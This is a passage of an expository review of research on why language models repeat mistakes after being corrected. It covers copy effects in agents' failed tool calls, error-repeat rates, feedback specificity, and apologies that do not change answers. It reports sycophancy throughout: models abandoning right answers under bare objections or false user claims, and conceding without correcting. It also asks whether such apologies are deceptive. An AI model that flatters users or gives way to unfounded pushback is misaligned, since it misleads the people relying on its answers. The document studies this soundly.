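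*When Context Misleads* (September 2026) is the nearest test of newer models, but it uses misleading examples instead of a wrong answer to the same question. It checks whether a model follows reality or the examples in its prompt when the two conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol did best among the frontier models tested, but it followed the examples in 40% of cases and reality in 50%. When Gemini 3.5 Flash gave one of those two answers, it chose reality only 14% of the time. Among Qwen3 models without chat training, larger versions were better at learning from examples and worse at resisting misleading ones. Users often want a model to follow their examples, though, so a high rate of following them doesn't necessarily mean that a model would repeat its own earlier answer.

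*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) had two OpenAI models revise their own first answers. GPT-5.2 went from 84.2% to 83.1% correct, and GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4%. Both drops are small, and GPT-5-mini's is within the normal variation between runs. Revising did not help overall, but most of the first answers were right, so these averages don't show what happened to the 16% of GPT-5.2's answers that started out wrong.

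*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (November 2026) tested whether models could keep track of a changing situation for 100 turns, with the difficulty held constant. With the full conversation in view, accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns. It held up when a checked summary of the current situation replaced the history. Once a model had misread the situation, its later replies could be consistent with that mistake and show none of the usual signs of an error.

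## Experiments that tell the model its answer was wrong

Cheng and colleagues found that labeling a wrong draft as wrong helped only some reasoning models. To find out why, researchers have to measure the copy effect and the correction effect separately. Gumaan measured them separately in AI agents, and the same calculation applies to a chatbot that has just apologized.

### Splitting the change into two effects

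Suppose an agent should write `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')` but instead calls the argument `contact_name`, which the software rejects. Gumaan calculated the log-probability of the wrong command in three contexts:

```
L0 = before any attempt
Ln = after the attempt and a neutral message ("Call recorded.")
Lf = after the attempt and the error message
```

The corrective gain, G, is L0 − Lf. It is positive if recording the failure made the wrong command less likely, as an error message is meant to, and negative if it made the command more likely.

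The neutral message splits the total change in two:

```
copy effect        = Ln − L0
correction effect  = Lf − Ln
copy + correction  = Lf − L0 = −G
```

Ln cancels out of the sum, but the two effects may still depend on each other. The correction effect is the effect of the error message when the wrong command is already in the context, and the same message might have a different effect without that command.

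Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, had a copy effect of 9.91 nats and a correction effect of 4.00, so its corrective gain was −13.91. For a typical item, the presence of the command multiplied its probability by about 20,000. The error message, which should have lowered that probability, multiplied it by another 55, for a total factor of about 1.1 million.

Such factors are hard to interpret, so Gumaan also compared the probability of the failed command with those of the correct command and two other wrong ones. The failed command's share of the four commands' total probability rose from 1.3% to 60.2%. With greedy decoding, the model still wrote the failed command exactly in only 3% of cases, since it can write many things besides those four commands.

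### What six small models did

Gumaan tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office, where they looked up contacts, wrote files and scheduled meetings. The corrective gain was negative for every model, and for at least 90% of the items in each. On average, the failed command's share among the four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The copy effect accounted for about 14.5 of the 17.4 nats of total change, or 83%.

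The rate of exact repeats under greedy decoding, given earlier as 19%, varied widely between models. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the failed command in 43%, 41% and 27% of cases. Qwen2.5-0.5B did so in 3%, and the other two models never did. SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B had the same corrective gain, −13.91, but SmolLM2-1.7B repeated the command nine times as often. We therefore can't tell from a large rise in log-probability how often a user would see the error again.

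The correction effect was small. In the office tasks, the error message made the failed command slightly more likely, perhaps because explaining the failure means naming the tool and its argument again. The command was about as likely after a message saying it had succeeded as after one saying it had failed.

Three of the models also repaired short Python programs, using error messages from the Python interpreter. This time the correction effect was in the right direction for at least one of them, SmolLM2-360M, but it was only −0.67 nats, compared with a copy effect of 71 nats. These totals are larger than those for office commands partly because programs have far more tokens. Per token, the corrective gain was close to −1 nat for both programs and office commands.

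Gumaan found that shortening the error message to a bare category had no measurable effect on the chance of a repeat. Adding the tool's full description and a hint about the right argument had no measurable effect either, nor did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. But quoting the failed command in the error message, which puts a second copy into the context, raised the command's log-probability by 0.71 nats.

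Each further failure in the record made the model more likely to repeat the command. The command's log-probability was 3.33 nats higher after two failures than after one, and 4.03 nats higher after three. Xu and colleagues found the same steep rise and leveling off for repeated sentences, but here every copy came with a message saying that it had failed.

Copying is harmful here because it favors the wrong command over the correct one. The correct command's log-probability rose by 4.30 nats on average, because it shares most of its tokens with the wrong command, but the wrong command gained about 13 nats more. When the record instead showed a different wrong command failing, and the command that Gumaan scored did not appear, the scored command's log-probability was 13.7 nats lower than when its own failure was on record. Most of the effect therefore depends on that particular string rather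 than on the presence of a failure.

Larger models did better because they copied less. Across the three SmolLM2 models, the copy effect fell from 21.7 to 16.1 to 11.7 nats as size increased, while the correction effect stayed between 2.2 and 2.5. A line fitted through all six models reaches a corrective gain of zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate. Leaving out one model at a time moves the crossing point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion.

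These experiments show clearly that an error message can fail to offset copying, but they are less informative about ordinary mistakes. A model is unlikely to write one of Gumaan's altered commands without prompting, so the command's probability starts low and can rise much more than it can fall. When Qwen2.5-0.5B made its own mistakes while working through 24 office tasks, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed action.

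### Larger models and their own mistakes

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, studied two larger models, Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. They wanted to help models find correct solutions in fewer attempts, to use as training material. Each model tried each problem 24 times. On most attempts it was given its previous answer and a verdict on it, and on every fifth attempt it started from a new draft.

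The problems came from MATH-500, a mathematics collection, and from two programming collections, LiveCodeBench and MBPP+. In mathematics, two wrong solutions counted as the same error if their final answers matched. In programming, they counted as the same error if the tests returned exactly the same feedback, such as the same failing input and output.

When the models saw the previous answer but weren't told it was wrong, they repeated its error 62.8% of the time. When they were also told it was wrong and given feedback, they repeated the error 35.9% of the time. Even the first prompt asked the model to look for mistakes and write a "corrected" answer, which may have discouraged some repeats, so this isn't quite a comparison between a correction and a neutral message.

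Chen and colleagues also had the models answer each problem 24 times with no history. Between 40% and 78% of the wrong answers matched an earlier wrong answer to the same problem, depending on the model and the collection. The models could not have copied these answers, because they had no access to their other attempts. Someone who keeps asking in new chats would therefore often get the same mistake again.

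Those percentages are high partly because a late answer can match any of up to 23 earlier ones. To compare them fairly with a conversation, the researchers calculated how often an independent answer makes the same error as one particular earlier answer. The table compares this rate with the rate when that earlier answer was in the context.

| Model and problems | No history | Old answer shown, no verdict | Old answer shown and called wrong |
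|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 16.6% | 73.4% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 23.3% | 66.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP+ | 40.9% | 85.0% | 55.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, LiveCodeBench | 9.7% | 47.1% | 27.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, MBPP+ | 38.2% | 78.9% | 36.4% |

The change from the first column of figures to the second is roughly the copy effect, and the change from the second to the third is roughly the correction effect, both in percentage points instead of nats. Averaged over the six rows, the chance of repeating the error rose from about 25% to 69%, then fell to 46%, so the correction undid about half of the rise. Only Olmo on MBPP+ ended up no more likely to repeat an error than if it had never seen its earlier answer.

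The rates in the table are higher than the averages of 62.8% and 35.9% because the table gives each attempt equal weight, while the averages give each problem equal weight. A problem on which the model keeps making the same mistake contributes many attempts to the table. The two versions with history also led to somewhat different errors, so the figures without history would change by up to seven points if matched to the middle column.

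The correction helped least in mathematics, where the model was told only that its answer was wrong. On MBPP+, where it was also shown which tests had failed, the repeat rate fell by more than 40 points for both models when each problem counted equally. The share of attempts that fixed the error rose from 17% to 55% for Qwen and from 26% to 65% for Olmo. The difference between the collections suggests that detailed feedback works better, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

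In a third version, the prompt included the verdict and feedback but not the model's old answer. On the mathematics problems, Qwen's repeat rate was 12.4%, compared with 51.6% when the old answer was also included, and it solved 53.0% instead of 30.9%. On the MBPP+ programming problems, however, Olmo fixed more of its errors when the prompt included its old program (68.5%) than when it didn't (59.1%). A failing test is probably easier to use alongside the code that failed.

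### Keeping a longer record of failures

A longer history adds more wrong answers that the model could copy, but also more evidence about what doesn't work. *A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 47 competitive programming problems. After each failed program, another model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested changes, and the GPT model tried again, up to three times. One version kept the whole conversation, and the other cleared it before each new attempt.

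With the full history, the share of new attempts that failed in the same way as the one before fell from 41.8% to 11.8% for GPT-5 and from 40.8% to 14.2% for GPT-4. This looks like strong evidence that models learn from a record of their failures, but we can learn little from it about copying, because both versions of the experiment appear to have shown the model its most recent wrong answer. The version without history still received the latest verdict and hint, and the prompt template includes the failed program.

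Tabassum and colleagues also defined "the same way" very broadly, comparing only the type of verdict from the online judge, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". Two programs with unrelated bugs count as repeating a failure if both give wrong answers. If a model reuses a faulty method and the verdict changes from "wrong answer" to "time limit exceeded", that counts as failing in a new way.

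The 11.8% figure may be low partly because models moved back and forth between types of failure. On a larger set of 200 problems, wrong answers made up 43% of the same GPT-5 setup's failures. If each failure were unrelated to the last, two in a row would both be wrong answers about 19% of the time, which is more than 11.8%. In one example from the paper, GPT-4's programs went from a wrong answer to a timeout, then to another wrong answer, and then to a correct solution.

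GPT-5 solved 40.4% of the problems with the history and 29.8% without it, and GPT-4 solved 25.5% with it and 17.0% without it. With only 47 problems, neither difference is statistically conclusive. Chen and colleagues found no such benefit when they showed their models the last three attempts instead of one, as the share of problems solved went from 82.71% to 82.67%. Their models got no hints from a second model, so the older hints may explain why the history helped GPT-4 and GPT-5.

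### How much the correction tells the model

A user can say only that something is wrong, point out the mistake, or explain how to fix it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared these kinds of feedback directly. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model insert one error into each, for instance by replacing the name of a software library with that of a similar one. They then asked two models to improve the flawed answers, with or without feedback about the error.

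Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with feedback that explained the fix. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 42.7% to 77.9%. The flawed answer was in the context with and without feedback, so the gain is due to the feedback. This comes close to measuring the correction effect, but it measures how often the model repaired the answer instead of the probability of the old answer.

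Vaguer feedback helped less. In a smaller test, telling Gemini only that a problem existed raised its repair rate by 3.4 percentage points. Naming the problem raised it by about 6, and explaining the fix raised it by 9.3. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding gains were 10.3, 16.7 and 31.6 points. In the date example, "that's wrong" is the vaguest kind of feedback, while "March has 31 days" names the problem but leaves the model to work out the new total.

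The inserted errors were probably easier to fix than a model's own mistakes. Another model had written the answers, and everything else in them was meant to be right, so the model doing the repair had no particular reason to hold the same false belief. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations, where users were reacting to the chatbot's own answers. Gemini resolved 70% of these complaints without seeing the feedback and 89% with it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26% and 53%.

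The figures from real conversations are less reliable, because an AI judge decided whether each revision dealt with the complaint. Its verdicts agreed well with a human's on the inserted errors but only weakly on the real conversations. AI judges also had trouble comparing whole answers. In real conversations where only Gemini's revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time. This may explain why earlier studies that relied on such preferences found little benefit from user feedback.

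### Ten rounds of good feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether excellent corrections fix nearly all of a model's mistakes, as they should if vague corrections are the only obstacle. Models had up to ten attempts at each problem and could see the full history. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained what had gone wrong. It had the correct answer and often a full solution, but a filter removed the final answer from its explanation. The models attempting the problems were three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

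Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and more slowly after that. The researchers compared each model's accuracy with a target, the accuracy it would reach if it made full use of the feedback. Even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below their target on problems from the AIME mathematics contest and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA science questions. Claude with extended thinking started well ahead of the others on the contest problems but also leveled off below its target.

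Detailed feedback worked much better than the bare message "The answer is wrong!" After up to ten attempts, Llama 4 Maverick had solved 73.3% of the 30 contest problems with detailed explanations and 46.6% with the bare message, a difference of eight problems. On GPQA, it reached 96.5% with detailed explanations and 85.9% with the bare message.

The GPQA result with the bare message is surprisingly low, because a model that only crossed out rejected options would get a four-option question right by its fourth attempt. But Jiang and colleagues report that on multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options across several rounds of feedback, repeating answers they had been told were wrong.

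The reason they did so is less clear. The researchers attributed most of the remaining errors to the models' failure to use good feedback, not to bad feedback. They found no sign that overconfidence or unfamiliar subject matter was responsible. Accuracy improved when they made the models reject earlier wrong answers, but it stayed below the target.

Either copying or a strong stored preference could explain why models return to old options. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't include a comparison where the model tries ten times without seeing its earlier answers. Some failures may also reflect a lack of ability. No model got above 20% on an unusual multiplication task that applied the rules of base 16, even after ten rounds, and a model that can't carry out the steps will fail whatever its context contains.

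### Saying "wrong" and supplying the answer

Users often object and give the right answer in the same message, so it is hard to tell which part works. Tran (2026) separated the two in *Not One Belief*. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways, changing only the user's next message.

| User's second message | Wrong answers fixed (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
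|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer, without an objection | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a false answer, without an objection | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a false answer | 0 | 30 |

A bare objection did far more harm than good. It fixed 12 wrong answers and spoiled 71 right ones, which fits the chatbot that changed its mind about a prime number each time someone asked whether it was sure. The objection unsettled the model without telling it where to go. Stating the correct answer fixed most of the errors, and it worked nearly as well without the objection. (Most of the 15 right answers apparently lost after a full correction are scoring errors.)

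The model accepted false answers almost as readily as true ones, so a successful correction doesn't show that it understood its mistake. Supplying the answer seems to work largely because it gives the model something else to copy. Of the repairs made at a later turn with the main correction messages, 61% to 71% repeated the user's wording exactly. A model told "it's 45" may therefore give the right number even if it still can't count the days.

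The pattern held for other models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In a selection of twelve combinations of model and question set, asking again fixed 0 to 11 answers out of 200, while a full correction fixed 48 to 116. The pattern was weaker for mathematical word problems, which the models answered without writing out their reasoning. Among answers that were still wrong after the user asked again, supplying the correct number fixed 44%, and "Try again" fixed 10%.

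Tran examined the 81 errors that remained after the first request to answer again. The model had repeated its answer in 67 cases and given a different wrong answer in 14. The request may have encouraged the repetition, because it included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong. Asking again, up to the tenth turn, fixed only three of the errors. Offering the model the option to abstain fixed none. It took that option for 94% of its wrong answers, but also for 62% of its right ones. Stating the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing.

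A fresh chat containing only the original question fixed none of the 81 errors either. In replications whose rules were set before any answers were collected, Tran found that fresh chats fixed 5% of 230 further errors by Qwen2.5-7B and none of the errors by Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-32B. These are stored errors, so removing the earlier attempt could not help.

But the zero is less informative than it looks because the models used greedy decoding, which should give the same answer in a fresh chat whether the model prefers it strongly or only slightly. With sampling, some of the 81 errors might have disappeared. When Chen and colleagues sampled independent answers without history, a particular error was repeated in only 10% to 41% of cases.

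Outside evidence worked the same way as a user's correction. Tran tested it on the original 81 errors and on those that Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B made in the replications, adding one sentence from documents about the question. The best sentence that contained the correct answer fixed 67% to 76% of the errors, depending on the model, while the best sentence without it fixed 2% to 12%. Sentences without the answer also reduced accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly, from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

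These results all come from short factual questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer can't work it out by trying harder. A correction that doesn't contain the answer should help more with mistakes in reasoning or code, as the failed tests did for the models on MBPP+.

### When the correction outweighs the copying

The findings that corrections help and that failed attempts make errors more likely come from different comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared contexts containing a corrected answer with contexts containing an uncorrected one. Gumaan compared contexts that included a record of the failure with contexts that had no such record. A model can therefore do better with a correction than with an uncorrected answer, but still do worse than it would with no record of the failure. This happened in five of the six rows of the table for Qwen3-8B and Olmo.

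The outcome also depends on how likely the error was to begin with. Copying has the most effect on an answer the model would hardly ever have given, such as Gumaan's altered commands. If the model already favors the wrong answer, copying may not make that answer much more likely, and a record of the failure may be the only thing that leads the model away from it. In Gumaan's test with the model's own mistakes, deleting failed actions from the record raised exact repeats from 31% to 80%. The follow-up study on games found the same difference between unlikely and likely moves.

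A correction is most likely to work when it brings new information, such as a failing test or the right answer, and the model is large enough to use it. Size alone can't account for the differences between the studies, because the tasks and errors also differed. Gumaan tested models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on office commands with inserted errors, while Chen and colleagues tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics and code, using the models' own errors. None of these experiments ran the same test on models from both size ranges, and none compared how often a frontier model from late 2026 repeats an error with how often it makes that error from a clean start.

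The experiments also defined "the same error" differently. Gumaan counts only exact greedy repeats, which leaves out reworded mistakes. Matching final answers catches a repeated mathematical error however the model explains it, but it also counts cases where the model reached the same wrong number through different reasoning. The judge's verdicts in *A-ProS* are so broad that the fall from 41.8% to 11.8% could happen without GPT-5 giving up any faulty idea. The drop from 62.8% to 35.9% in Qwen3-8B and Olmo is better evidence that corrections reduce repetition, because that measure tracks specific wrong answers and test failures.

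## Why an apology does not change the next answer

Chatbots readily apologize for an error even when the correction doesn't stop them from repeating it. A model writes the apology and then the new answer, one token at a time, and the two can depend on different parts of the context.

### What each part of the reply depends on

The table breaks down the second reply in the date example and lists the text that probably does most to produce each part.

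| Words in the second reply | Main influence |
|---|---|
| "You're right, and I apologize for the mistake." | The user's objection |
| "March has 31 days." | The user's correction, which contains the same fact |
| "There are" | The question and the opening of the first reply |
| "44 days" | The first reply, plus any stored error about the length of March |

Apologizing and correcting the answer are only partly separate, because the model reads the whole context for every token. But an objection makes an apology likely whatever the question was, and the model can apologize without doing any arithmetic. To write "45", it has to redo the calculation with the right length for March, unless the user has supplied the number.

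An apology that restates the error may even make the model more likely to repeat it. "I apologize for saying there are 44 days" puts "44 days" into the context a second time, just before the model answers again. Gumaan found that quoting a failed command in an error message made the command more likely, and quoting an error in an apology could have the same effect. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes an apology that gives an average as "approximately 12.167, not 11", which repeats the old number but also gives the model a new one to use.

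In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested how much an apology depends on the wording of the complaint. They collected answers from 14 models, then challenged each answer in mild ("I don't think that's quite right"), medium and strong ("That's completely false") terms. Models apologized in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. The challenged answers were the same, so the stronger wording must have caused the increase.

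Of the 32,340 replies, 32.7% contained an apology, and 58.7% of those kept the original claim. Replies without an apology kept it 68.1% of the time, so users can infer little from an apology about whether the answer has changed. Most of the replies that apologized and kept the claim are not apologize-then-repeat loops, because about 96% of the first answers to factual questions were right, and a model should keep a right answer. An AI judge labeled the replies, and it was much better at spotting apologies than at judging how far a claim had changed.

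### Where the habit comes from

Developers usually turn a text predictor into a chatbot by first training it on example conversations, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then makes the model more likely to write responses like those that people, or AI systems used in their place, rated highly. Researchers have often blamed preference training for how readily chatbots give in.

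Much of the evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers challenged five AI assistants with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and measured apologies separately from changed answers. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from a collection of human preferences on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then used these features to predict which response people had preferred. Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors, but people also favored truthful responses, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

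This gives models some reason to agree with users, but it doesn't show that preference training created the habit of apologizing. There is evidence that RLHF, a common form of preference training, strengthens sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes that evidence as mostly observational.

Later studies tested models saved after each stage of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to models with seven or eight billion parameters. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models trained only to predict text mostly kept their right answers. In every comparison the researchers could make, versions with further training gave up more right answers than the model they came from. The effect was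 already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then weakened it in the Tülu 3 models and strengthened it in the OLMo 2 models.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) also found that most sycophancy was in place before preference training. They ran three sycophancy tests on three model families. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already scored at least 92% of what it would score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons.

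One of their results seems to contradict the study by Yao and colleagues. When the user disputed a right answer, the plain text predictors gave in more often than the chat models. Llama 3.1, the predictor behind Tülu 3, gave in 59.0% of the time, compared with 50.9% after supervised fine-tuning. In Yao and colleagues' study, the same predictor abandoned at most about 20% of its right answers.

The kind of objection probably explains most of this difference. Yao and colleagues used a bare complaint, while Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that could suggest another answer and support it with arguments or citations. When the user in Yao's study named a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 accepted it about half the time. A model trained only to predict text seems to follow claims in its context, while later training makes it back down even when the user gives no other answer or argument.

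Neither study counted apologies, but example conversations are a likely source of their wording because they show the model how an assistant responds to a complaint. A model that learned to apologize in response to complaints would do so whether or not it could find the mistake.

Apologies may also keep users in the conversation. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* reports that apologies were the strongest positive predictor of continued engagement, but they may not have caused it. Students who point out errors may be more engaged to begin with.

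### Conceding without correcting

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) measured how a model responds to a complaint that contains no new information. Their model, Resonance-8B, predicts the main product of a chemical reaction. After its first answer to each of 5,000 test reactions, they sent one of several messages, whether or not the answer was right. The table gives the results for the fully trained version.

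| What happened after the first answer | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered again from a clean start | 25.1% | 17.4% |
| The user asked for a review | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| The user said there might be an issue | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| The user said the answer was wrong | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| The user said the answer was right | 2.6% | 1.7% |

After being told it was wrong, the model changed about 13 answers from right to wrong and about four from wrong to right for every 100 reactions. Two earlier versions lost 31.0% and 21.5% of their right answers after the same message, and fixed about 6% of their wrong ones.

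The clean start fixed almost three times as many errors as the complaint did. Copying could explain this, because when the model received the complaint, it could see its old answer but not the reasoning behind it. The figures don't show how many of the remaining wrong answers matched the first ones, so some failures may have been new errors.

After the complaint, Resonance-8B wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" about four times as often as after a neutral request for a review, yet its accuracy fell. It is a small, specialized model, and only 11% of the reasoning examples it first learned from contained such phrases. A general chatbot trained more on revising its work might respond better to the same complaint.

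Revising answers more readily can also make a model less accurate. In the math study by Lachenmaier and colleagues, the DeepSeek model that corrected most of its wrong answers to solvable problems kept only 56.6% of its right ones after being asked "Are you sure?" About 95% of its first answers had been right, so it lost far more right answers than it gained.

The same study included problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Models often pointed this out and gave a number anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the missing information in 69.7% of its wrong answers to these problems, and Microsoft's Phi-4 did so in 42.2%. The models had instructions to put a final answer in a box, which may have encouraged them to supply a number. The percentages are rough because they come from a simple text classifier with 75% accuracy.

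### Knowing better without taking it back

Models can also fail to admit an error that they have the knowledge to recognize. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They collected the models' wrong answers to questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." They then asked the models separately where each person was born or what the person did for a living, and kept only the wrong answers that the model contradicted in these checks.

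When the researchers put such an answer back after the original question and let the model continue writing, it took back at most about 25% of the wrong answers. On questions about celebrities' children, one model took back only 1.5%. The experiment included no user complaints that could prompt an apology.

Sometimes the model stopped before it could take back a wrong answer. On questions about people's birthplaces and professions, Llama 3.1 ended its reply immediately after the answer 74% of the time. Adding the word "is" after the answer forced it to continue, and the share of wrong answers it took back rose from about 26% to 57%. The same change made no real difference on the celebrity questions.

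### Is the apology insincere?

A user who reads "I'll be more careful" and then sees "44 days" again may feel deceived. To make a knowingly false promise, a speaker must recognize at the time that they won't keep it. A chatbot's promise can fail even if nothing inside the model marked it as false, because the promise, like a user's correction, only adds text to the context. If the earlier attempt has a stronger influence on the next answer, the model will repeat the error.

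The wording of an apology is poor evidence for choosing between these explanations. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the models' text identified the kind with 57.8% accuracy, while the models' internal activity separated the three perfectly from layer 14 onward. Similar words can therefore accompany different internal states, although this doesn't mean that one of those states is deceptive.

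Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier on trivia questions from other collections to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. They call its score a measure of the model's "belief" in an answer. When a model failed to take back a wrong answer, the score was usually high, as if the answer were right. This counts against the idea that the model had registered the error and was hiding it. The knowledge it used in the separate checks apparently had little influence while it was answering.

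They also altered the internal activity at the end of the answer. Pushing it in the direction associated with wrong answers made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and pushing it the other way nearly eliminated retractions. The effect didn't depend on whether the answer was wrong. In the version with "is" added, pushing toward the wrong-answer direction led Llama 3.1 to retract 97% of its wrong answers about birthplaces and professions, but only half of its retractions were justified.

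The same measure could help test an apologize-then-repeat loop if researchers took it after the apology and again as the model repeated "44 days". A high score for the repeated answer would suggest that the apology did not affect what followed. A low score would make it more plausible that the model knew the answer was false, but wouldn't establish that it intended to mislead. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, models openly judged a draft wrong and still produced solutions that resembled it. Yang and Jia studied answers that nobody had challenged, so their results can't settle what happens after an apology.

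### When an apology includes a diagnosis

An apology can improve the next answer if it includes some of the work of correcting the error. In the date example, the chatbot could write, "I counted March as 30 days. It has 31, so 28 days remain after 3 March, and 28 plus 17 is 45." The correct total is then already in the context when the chatbot states its new answer.

When people diagnose a mistake, they often plan a specific fix for it. *TEC* (2026) collected 2,946 notes that people wrote after failing to solve a problem. When they diagnosed a formatting error, they planned to correct the format in 57% of cases. In one example, someone trying to find out who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes" realized they had misread the question and succeeded on the second attempt. A language model without search tools failed all five times. However, the notes only record what people planned to do, and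 even a sensible plan can lead to a wrong answer.

Evidence is mixed on whether models benefit from diagnosing their own mistakes. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, without copying items from a standard psychological test. After each failure, the model explained what had gone wrong and wrote advice for its next attempt. The average share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44% after the retries.

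Written explanations produced the largest gain, but their advantage wasn't statistically clear within six of the eight models. Simply trying again worked about as well as keywords or step-by-step instructions, so much of the improvement may have come from having another chance. Of the failed retries, 85.4% had the same kind of fault as before, compared with the 74.7% expected by chance given how common each fault was.

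In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads and wrongly said that it wasn't part of the standard test. On the next attempt, the model gave the same justification and chose the riddle again. Its explanation was specific, but it contained the false belief that had caused the first failure.

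## Whether it matters that the earlier answer was the model's own

When o4-mini chose the lily-pad riddle a second time, its context contained its justification for the first choice. That justification might have misled the model no matter who wrote it, or it might have influenced the model more because the model had written it.

These possibilities predict different results in the date example. Suppose the software leaves "There are 44 days" in the context but adds that another assistant wrote it. An induction head would still promote "44", because it matches tokens regardless of their author. But if the model favors its own answers, the new attribution should make it more likely to drop 44.

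A model can identify its own earlier answer only from the markers and descriptions in the context, or perhaps from the style, so researchers can change the answer's apparent author without changing its text.

A clear effect of authorship wouldn't prove that the model is attached to its own answers. People agree with themselves more often than with strangers, so a good text predictor should predict the same of the speakers in a conversation. In the calculation with the careful and the confused source, an error was evidence about whoever had made it. In the same way, "44 days" is weaker evidence about the model's next turn if the context attributes it to someone else. An effect of authorship is therefore evidence against only the simplest form of copying, which ignores who said what.

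### When the earlier answer is a single letter

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) report the clearest effect of authorship in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with public weights, 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. After the model chose one of the two options, a second message gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank, and the message included an accuracy rating for the adviser, from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could choose the advice for each condition.

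In half of the conditions, the researchers hid Gemma's first answer by replacing its letter with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the letter was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden.

These averages combine very different cases. When the letter was visible, Gemma changed its answer only if the adviser disagreed, and it did so in 39.2% of those cases, compared with 85.0% when the letter was hidden. With the letter hidden, it also changed its answer about 12% of the time when the advice was blank, because the researchers sampled its replies and small changes in the prompt can change a close decision. Showing the letter also raised the probability Gemma gave its first choice by about 21 percentage points.

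Three other models showed the same bias. OpenAI's o1-preview changed its answer 18.1% of the time when its earlier answer was visible and 42.6% when it was hidden. GPT-4o hardly ever changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. But seeing the earlier answer made little difference when the adviser disagreed, as GPT-4o then changed 83.8% of visible answers and 87.9% of hidden ones.

Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the letter was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the gap had disappeared. Gemma could still have copied the visible letter, so this is strong evidence that labeling the answer as another model's mattered. The researchers attribute the original gap to a drive for self-consistency.

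The new message changed more than the answer's stated author, though. It also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original message didn't mention the accuracy of Gemma's own answer. A model might reasonably ignore an answer from a source of unknown quality. The new message also invited Gemma to change "the original answer of LLM 1" instead of "your original answer", so keeping the letter no longer meant keeping its own choice.

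In another test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, which it could always do correctly. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong letter, the model changed that letter 74.5% of the time. When they showed it its real answer, it made a change 8.8% of the time. They conclude that simple copying can't explain the bias. The test does rule out blind copying, but a weaker tendency to copy could still make a letter more likely, even if an easy calculation usually overrides it. The model also kept an obviously wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, although the advice in the prompt may account for some of these.

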